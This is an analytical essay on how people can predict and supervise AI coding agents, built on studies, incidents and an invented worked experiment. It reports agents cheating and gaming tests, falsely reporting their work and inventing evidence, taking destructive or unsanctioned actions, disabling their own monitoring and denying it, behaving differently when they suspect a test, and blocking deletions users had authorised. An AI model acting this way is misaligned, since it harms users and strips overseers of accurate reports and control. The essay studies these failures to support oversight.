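Written instructions influence agents but don't guarantee that they comply. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks with and without instructions not to cheat. The instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest wording, and four cheated more when told not to. A user who has seen an agent obey an instruction many times could easily mistake the instruction for an enforced rule.

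### Mode confusion and unexpected means

Wiener's questions help separate the surprises that resemble cockpit cases from those that do not.

| Question the user could not answer | What happened | Closest cockpit case |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | An agent reported undoing a change that was still in place | The false sensor reading on the Lion Air flight |
| Why is it doing that? | Codex blocked deletions that the user had authorised | The aircraft that flew level past its descent point |
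| How did we get into that mode? | A "demo mode" for sharing the screen turned off a user's permissions for three days | The entry into open descent at Bangalore |
| What will it do next? | An agent failed to move some folders and deleted them instead | None |

The blocked deletions are a clear case of mode confusion. Users of the Codex desktop app had given the agent full access and told it never to ask for approval. A hidden policy for each task overrode that setting, and the only explanation on the screen was "blocked by policy". One user had to take apart the app's code to find out which mode was active. As with Degani's cruise control, displaying the true state would have removed the confusion.

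The deleted folders are a different kind of surprise. The user knew what the agent was doing and why. When the move failed because the destination was not empty, the agent permanently deleted the originals, five project folders with no backup. Earlier in the session it had moved files to the trash, where the user could have recovered them, so its past behaviour suggested that it would be careful. Only the user's account supports this case. A mode display would not have warned the user, because no mode had changed. The agent chose its own substitute for the failed move, whereas an autopilot that cannot carry out a manoeuvre falls back on responses its designers chose.

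Supervisors can also miss an unexpected method because the result looks right. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development project. The agent set them up, but it chose a database costing $375 a month and duplicated other services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30.

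### When the agent's own report is wrong

Pilots often misread or overlooked the mode annunciator, the cockpit display that shows which mode the autopilot is in, but the display was usually correct. Users of coding agents rely heavily on what the agent writes about its own work, and that can be false.

Al Hasan and Biswas screened 16,586 GitHub reports and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary use. In 86, an agent described an action or investigation without evidence that it had taken place. In 53, an agent produced false evidence, such as an invented log. One developer told an agent to add new code to a live system without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, the system failed to start, and the agent then falsely reported that it had reversed the change.

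Asking an agent whether it cheated may not get a true answer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found cheating in all its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in one set of tests would not admit to cheating when asked.

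False reports also turn up in everyday work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They used a language model to find episodes in which the developer objected to or corrected something, and people checked samples of the results. The 16,118 episodes fall into seven overlapping categories.

| What the developer objected to | Share of episodes |
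|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction or limit | 38% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreporting the state of its own work | 23% |
| Writing faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosing the project or the problem | 12% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10% |
| Running a malformed command | 3% |

A developer may half expect mistakes in the first attempt, so not every correction follows a surprise. The first and third categories are probably the closest to automation surprises, because in them a stated limit did not hold or a claim turned out to be untrue.

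Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message they sent. Broken limits and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes as the share of faulty code fell, though false reports did not necessarily become more common overall. This suggests that agents improved faster at programming than at staying within limits or describing their work accurately, but the mix of agents and tasks also changed.

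### Noticing in time

In 16 of Yan's 30 episodes, the user noticed the problem only after it had done damage. Nine users noticed while the agent was acting and five soon afterwards. None noticed before the action began, but the selection method nearly guaranteed this, because an episode had to include a consequential action or change of control. A user who foresaw the action and prevented it would not have appeared in the sample.

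Users who noticed a problem could not always contain it. Their interventions succeeded fully in six episodes, partly in eight and not at all in another eight. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits that nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, but the instruction also prompted it to reverse its edits, which the user did not expect. It ran the command to do so without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work.

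Supervising several agents at once makes it harder to notice what each one is doing. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers, who most often ran three sessions together. They missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what. Reading all the agents' output is also impractical. The paper cites measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, while adults read about five.

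They then built a tool with a shared plan, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers tried short programming tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised about one more agent at their busiest and found it easier to keep track of the work. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the results fit Dekker and Woods's distinction between observability and redirection, because a dashboard can show that an agent needs help without showing how to correct it.

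Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an agent sabotaged code while working with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect it. Even when a monitoring system displayed a warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it, because they approve so many requests that they stop reading them carefully, and because they get less practice at the skills they would need to catch a mistake. This is a position paper, not an experiment, and much of its evidence comes from older automation or from people using AI for other work, such as writing essays. The paper makes the decline plausible, but nobody has yet shown it by following supervisors of agents over several years.

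Some of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who supervise coding agents. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They relied on the plan instead of predicting the agent's actions themselves.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

Collections of agent incidents, like the pilots' reports, can't show how often surprises happen, because nobody counts the uneventful sessions. How researchers collect cases also affects how serious the problem appears.

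Al Hasan and Biswas rated 60% of their incidents as high or critical severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's collection of 3,607 unverified user reports, *Your AIs don't do what you want*, rates 3.4% as severe and another 17.1% as significant. Tang and colleagues, who used recorded sessions instead of complaints, found damage that was hard to reverse in 11 of 16,118 episodes, or 0.07%. The scales differ, but much of the gap is probably because people rarely file public reports about minor annoyances. Tang and colleagues' sample is also selective, since the developers chose to share their sessions, and these developers often corrected the agent before it could do more harm.

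Company disclosures are also incomplete. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that the company seems to have known about another incident for months before the public did. In that incident, its agents used an old wiki as a message board.

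OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent falsely denied doing so. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. An autopilot's manufacturer, by contrast, could normally look up the rule behind a surprise.

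Companies occasionally publish how many records they searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into outside systems. A search for equally serious cases in about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, found only those four. That is reassuring about the number of such incidents, but dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful rate, because an agent could break into an outside system only if it had internet access, and most of the transcripts showed no sign of that. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests where someone had connected the agent to the internet by mistake.

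### How regular an agent's behaviour is

Repeated tests can measure a rate because the researchers know how many runs there were. The security company Gray Swan published such rates in December 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to finish the job. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was using.

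Cheating rates differ widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Whether an AI agent is predictable in this respect therefore depends heavily on the model.

A supervisor who knew only these averages could predict that Astra would not cheat in a given run and be right more than 99% of the time in these tests. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best guess would be that it would cheat, which would be wrong in 37% of runs. Knowing the scenario could improve both forecasts, because cheating may be concentrated in a few situations. In another set of tests, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated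 in most environments and cheated substantially in only two. A low average would therefore understate the risk for a supervisor whose work resembles one of those two.

Cheating rates also vary between tests of the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs (margin of error 1.2% to 7.8%) but in about 30% of peralice's. Gray Swan found the same rate for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, whereas peralice found that Opus cheated about three times as often as Fable. A cheating rate therefore describes how a model behaves in the situations tested, and it may not hold for the other work a supervisor gives the model.

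An AI agent can behave differently each time it runs the same test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs (21%) of a cybersecurity test. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between about 11% and 35%. At a rate of 21%, five runs in a row would include no such actions about 31% of the time, and a supervisor who had watched those five could easily have concluded that the sixth would be safe.

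Mythos 5's answers to questions did not reliably predict its actions either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulations. The model often took harmful actions even though, when asked directly, it said they would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A supervisor who asks an agent what would be wrong therefore learns more about what the agent knows than about what it will do.

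### From one agent to a group

Testing each agent separately can also mislead supervisors about how a team will behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Most of the agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit the correct code and accept the failure, or report the faulty test.

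Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of what its teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The single-agent rate is a poor forecast for such a team. If 16 agents each had a 7% chance of cheating and acted independently, the chance of at least one cheat would be

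1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 69%

and the average number of cheats would be about one. But if the check accepted that one cheat and the other 15 agents saw it, about 14 of them would cheat in the next round at the rate Vaid measured. This calculation is only illustrative, because the chance of a first cheat varied with the instructions. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

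In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading among AI agents. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take acceptance as permission to cheat, and that the record also shows them how to pass the faulty test. Agents copied rejected cheats less often than accepted ones, which supports the first explanation. The second would explain why they copied rejected cheats at all.

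Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see six neighbours' work, none of it marked as accepted. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating three rounds later, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. In these networks, the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

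Some models resisted copying cheats much better than others. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. That result may depend on the setting, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid's results are strong evidence that agents can influence one another. But the tasks all involved a single faulty test, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat, so the results do not show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

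### From tests to work

Any of these test results could be a poor guide to how an AI model behaves in real work if the model recognises or suspects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. A model can consider this and still behave as it would in real use, so the figure does not show that the test results were wrong.

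Anthropic's own analysis comes closer to linking awareness with behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic did not report whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so a supervisor cannot use the figure to correct a forecast.

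In a small experiment, peralice tried to measure the effect directly by adding one sentence to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

If other tests had a similar effect, they could seriously understate how often an agent cheats. Let a be the share of runs in which the agent believes it is in a test, r₁ its cheating rate in those runs and r₂ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

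a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₂

If an agent cheated in 7% of runs when it believed it was in a test and 34% when it didn't, then an agent that believed this in 96% of test runs would cheat in about 8% of them. If it believed this only 10% of the time at work, it would cheat in about 31% of runs there. These numbers come from different models and tests, and suspecting a test may affect an agent less than being told about one. But if the effect is real, more test runs would only give a more precise estimate of the 8% rate, while the supervisor needs to know the 31% rate.

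The same uncertainty affects claims that newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models did better. If the improvement came from training, a supervisor can reasonably expect some of it to carry over to ordinary work, but if it came from awareness of the test, the agent may behave worse at work than it did in the test.

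## Which kinds of transparency help a supervisor predict an AI agent

The experimental MD-11 display was wired to the flight management computer, so it showed the pilot the same choice of behaviour that the aircraft was following. This gave it a great advantage over most AI explanations.

A language model writes an AI agent's explanation the same way it writes any other text, usually with no direct link to what caused the action. It can therefore give a sensible reason for an action that had a different cause. A supervisor who predicts the agent's behavior from the stated reason will be right only when the actual cause leads to the same behavior.

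| Measure | Question it helps answer | How far ahead | What ties it to the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan shown before action | What will it do next? | The whole task | The agent reads the plan but may depart from it |
| Preview of effects | What will this action change? | One action or a few | Software that runs only the previewed action |
| Visible reasoning | Why is it doing that? | The next few steps | A partial link that varies by model and task |
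| Explanation given afterwards | Why did it do that? | Similar cases later | Often nothing |
| Tools that read internal states | Why is it doing that? | Mainly the present step | A direct reading that is hard to interpret |
| Published statement of intended behaviour | What would it do in a new situation? | Until the next retraining | Training, which may not carry over |
| Failure rates by type of task | How often will it go wrong? | Many runs | The likeness between the tests and the work |
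| Update notice | Can I still rely on past experience? | Until the next update | The completeness of the notice |
| Hard limits | What can it not do? | As long as the limit stands | Software that enforces the limit |

### Plans and previews

Several coding tools now have a plan mode, in which the agent asks questions and writes a plan for the user to approve before it acts. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a plan mode for spreadsheets. Each of 24 people did one task with plan mode and a comparable task without it. Each plan had at most seven one-sentence steps.

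With plan mode, people sent fewer messages correcting the finished spreadsheet (1.4 on average, against 2.2). But the spreadsheets were much the same, as were people's ratings of how unexpected the result was. Only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan they saw. Much of the benefit seems to have come from the agent's questions, since people answered 88 of the 99 it asked. Those answers helped the agent anticipate what the user wanted, but a supervisor needs to anticipate what the agent will do. Kumar and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the agent's actions, so it is unknown whether the plan would have helped with that.

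Their plan also only loosely constrained the behaviour. One agent wrote the plan, and a second agent, which could read it, was instructed to carry it out, but nothing else made the second agent follow it.

Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Plover*, describe a problem with agents that operate ordinary software through the screen. If an unexpected dialog box appears while an agent is filling in a long form, the agent can change its approach and carry on without the user ever learning what changed or why. Their system, Plover, keeps the plan on the screen, shows every revision to it, and revises only the steps the agent has not yet carried out.

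In one study, an agent attempted 38 hard tasks alone and fell short on 26. When those 26 were rerun with an expert who watched the plan and stepped in about twice per task, 23 went better and 17 succeeded completely. Some might have gone better on a second attempt even without the expert. This is fair evidence that a visible plan helps an expert repair a task, but repairing a task is easier than predicting that it will need repair.

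A preview shows the effects of an action instead of the agent's intention. *Coarse Intent, Fine Physics* (2026) describes an agent that pushes a T-shaped block in a simulation. The agent writes a set of movement commands, and a learned model of the physics returns five images of where the block will probably go. When the agent commits, the software runs exactly the commands the agent last previewed and ignores any later edits.

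In this system the agent makes the previews for itself, but the same rule would suit a human supervisor because the commands can't change between approval and action. The rule guarantees which commands the agent will carry out, but the forecast can still be wrong about the block. The rule also covers only the next two and a half seconds.

A preview of an email can be exact, because the supervisor sees the text and the recipients. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that almost all the students who tried a general-purpose agent were unhappy when it sent an email without showing it to them first. They did not want interruptions while it searched their files. Previewing every step may also be impossible, because later steps often depend on the results of earlier ones. Previews are therefore most useful just before the few actions that nobody can undo.

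### Whether the visible reasoning is the real reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

In a common test, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B with the hint and something else without it, the hint caused the answer. The researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study found that reasoning models acknowledged such hints less than 20% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a later comparison of 12 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Because results vary this much, a supervisor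 cannot assume that a figure for one model applies to another. The two studies also used different models, so the higher figures in the later one do not show that reasoning became more faithful.

Planted hints are artificial, and a model's explanations might mention ordinary causes more often. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. An AI investigator changed one detail of a prompt at a time, sampled up to 30 responses to each version, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

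In one case, a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning gave the show's popularity as the cause. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses. A supervisor who believed the stated reason would have expected the model to keep picking the show, and would have been wrong 26 times.

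Reasoning can also mislead by leaving something out. When a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator", the model instead wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In its reasoning, the model planned the story's geopolitics, but in 27 of 30 samples it gave no sign of how it would portray Wilson. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews work that separates faithfulness from monitorability because reasoning can appear faithful and still omit the factor a supervisor most needs to see.

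Visible reasoning is still worth having. Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI predictor to judge which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Its score was how often it ranked a change that altered behaviour above one that did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predictor scored 0.87 when it could read the model's reasoning, and 0.81 in a separate evaluation without reasoning. The two evaluations used different cases, so the comparison is only suggestive.

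That advantage may be shrinking. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model has to write out its intermediate results, a reader can follow some of its actual reasoning, but more capable models have to do this on fewer tasks.

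When predicting what an agent will do, a supervisor learns much more from visible reasoning that is alarming than from reasoning that isn't. For example, if an agent writes that it is about to delete a backup, the supervisor should stop it.

### Explanations given afterwards

An explanation of a past action helps with prediction if it reveals a rule that the model will apply again. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models. A model might judge from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model then predicted the first one's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered is

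G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

G ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written for the same answer by other models, even stronger ones.

But about 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that, when the numbers were equal, it would not take active measures on principle. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

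Karvonen and colleagues got a less favourable result with open-ended behaviour. Explanations from models that had not been trained to explain themselves did not help predictors. After that training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. The difference in tasks probably accounts for much of the disagreement. An agent's work is more like a long conversation, where almost anything could have caused the behaviour, than a patient profile, which has a handful of features that an explanation can name.

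All those predictors were AI models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, which makes G about 5%. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They saw the explanations in a second round, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time. Still, a large rise in confidence with hardly any rise in accuracy is the most worrying effect an explanation could have on a supervisor. An AI judge agreed with these people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so results from AI predictors may be a poor guide to how human supervisors would do.

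### Reading the model's internal states

Interpretability tools examine the numbers a model computes as it works, rather than its description of itself. Because those numbers do drive the model's behaviour, the tools should be the closest equivalent to the MD-11's wire.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three transparency methods. One answers questions about a model's internal state, another describes the state in ordinary language, and the third breaks it down into a list of active concepts. In each trial, an AI predictor read a conversation and judged whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

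In one case, a model called Gemma misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses because the names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min", misled it. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses. A predictor with a good view of the model's workings should have predicted this.

None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's output described the first as causing the second for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

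The same kinds of tool have helped researchers find hidden behaviours that others had deliberately trained into a model, where the planted concept stands out. The tools may therefore be better at warning that something is wrong than at predicting what a model will do. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand models fully to work that can help with safety soon, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

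### Stated character in new situations

Some developers publish a description of how their model should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic also uses it in training. Such a description could help a supervisor predict the model in situations that nobody has tested, where a failure rate is no use, but only if training has made the model match the description.

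*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence on this. The researchers tested a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI had behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also included good reasons for behaving well, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

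However, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Training the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas of their own produced the same improvement on the original test with a small fraction of the data, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

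A low score on a familiar test can come from a narrow habit or from something more like a character, and a supervisor cannot tell which from the score alone. Knowing how the developer trained the model can help. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical final training could adopt different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour they had learned from beforehand.

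A model's character may also depend on details that seem irrelevant. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A company that runs the model under its own brand name might want to test it under that name.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, which showed that some methods carry over to some tests, but it makes the constitution a weak basis for a confident forecast in an unfamiliar situation. A supervisor can reasonably use the constitution for a first guess, but should abandon that guess quickly if the agent behaves differently. None of these experiments tested whether people who had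 read the constitution could predict the model better than people who had not.

### Failure rates and update notices

No one has to understand an agent to measure how often it fails. Failure rates help a supervisor decide which tasks to delegate and how many results to check, but a supervisor cannot use them to tell which run will fail. As the tests of cheating showed, supervisors need a separate rate for each kind of task.

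Rates also go out of date. Richard and colleagues recommend that testers state in advance what would make their evidence outdated, and that a named person take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty.

An update notice should be one of those triggers, but a description of the change may not reveal its effects. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to some chat-based safety training, even though the tools didn't help with the requests. To their surprise, the model then misbehaved much less when it worked as an agent. Supervisors would have had no reason to expect this from a notice that mentioned only the added tools.

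A more useful notice would report how the old and new versions did on the same tasks. That takes a lot of testing when failures are rare. By a standard calculation, a developer would need about 1,100 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%.

### Making the agent predictable by restricting it

Kumar and colleagues first used a single agent to make a plan and carry it out. They told it not to edit the spreadsheet while planning, but it sometimes tried to. They then split it into two agents and gave the planner no editing tools. After that, users could be sure that planning would not change their spreadsheet, however the model reasoned and however its developers retrained it.

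Restricting an agent's actions leaves its supervisor fewer possibilities to consider. An agent that can choose among 12 kinds of action at each step has 248,832 (12⁵) possible five-step sequences, while an agent with four kinds has 1,024. But the smaller count is misleading if one of the four is "run any command", which allows nearly everything. A useful limit restricts the agent's effects, such as which folders it can change or how much money it can spend.

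The cost is that the agent can no longer do useful things that need the forbidden action. Southwest paid that cost when it covered the navigation buttons on its 737s. Suppose that a share q of tasks needs the action and each of those is worth v, while in a share h of tasks the agent would misuse the action and do damage worth d. Blocking it pays if

h·d > q·v

As a made-up example, if an agent needs to delete files in 10% of its tasks and each task is worth $20, banning deletion costs an average of $2 per task. If the agent would otherwise delete something valuable in one task in 1,000, at a cost of $5,000, the ban saves an average of $5 per task. A ban on reading files would probably cost more than it saves.

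Having an agent ask for approval before an action often costs less than banning the action. If checking each deletion takes $3 of a person's time, the average cost falls to $0.30 per task. This works only if people read the requests, and they become less likely to do so as the number of requests grows. *Assistant or Actor?* therefore suggests letting users set how much freedom the agent has for each type of action.

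Limits can also cause surprises. Users of Codex could not tell why it had blocked deletions they had authorised. The agent that failed to move some folders found a worse way to finish the job. Supervisors need to see where the limits are and what the agent does when it reaches one.

### A worked test

Most of these studies did not measure how well supervisors predict an agent's actions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two ways to measure prediction. In forward simulation, people predict what a model will do with a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see the model's answer to one input, then predict how it will respond to a changed version of that input. Researchers can easily adapt forward simulation to agents by pausing a recording and asking people what the agent will do next.

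Suppose researchers want to test whether seeing a coding agent's plan helps supervisors predict what it will do next. The numbers here are invented. The researchers randomly assign 300 supervisors to three groups of 100. The first group sees the agent's actions so far, the second also sees its plan, and the third sees both and gets a notice whenever the agent revises the plan. At each of 40 pauses, supervisors predict which of two actions the agent will take next, such as repairing the code or changing the test, and rate their confidence from 50% to 100%.

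The agent follows its usual pattern in 36 of the cases and breaks it in the other four, for instance because a folder it needs is not empty or because correct code cannot pass the test. Some of the 36 should look as unusual as the four, so that supervisors cannot score well by predicting a break whenever something seems odd.

Accuracy is the share of correct choices. Supervisors are well calibrated if they are right about 80% of the time when they are 80% confident. The Brier score combines the two. If fᵢ is the confidence in the chosen action, and oᵢ is 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong, the score over N forecasts is

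B = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in a group gives the same confidence for each kind of case.

| Invented results | No plan | Plan | Plan and notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cases: correct | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| Usual cases: confidence | 80% | 92% | 90% |
| Usual cases: Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
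| Pattern-breaking cases: correct | 40% | 25% | 70% |
| Pattern-breaking cases: confidence | 75% | 90% | 72% |
| Pattern-breaking cases: Brier score | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| All cases: correct | 76% | 85% | 90% |
| All cases: Brier score | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Showing supervisors the plan alone improves their accuracy and Brier score over all cases combined, but it makes them worse at foreseeing the breaks and much more confident when they are wrong. Over 1,000 forecasts, it would prevent 108 false alarms and cause 15 more missed breaks. If a missed break does more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm, supervisors would be better off without the plan.

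The averages can also hide a failure to predict when the agent will break its usual pattern. A program that always predicted the usual action with 90% confidence would be right 90% of the time and have a Brier score of 0.09, which equals the best group's overall result, but it would miss every break. The researchers should therefore report the pattern-breaking cases separately and decide beforehand how much weight to give them.

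The recordings should come from real work where possible, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The researchers should also check whether the agent follows its plan, by changing a step in an approved plan and running the agent again. If the agent acts as it did before, the plan does not control that step, and supervisors can use the plan to predict it only when the agent would have done it anyway.
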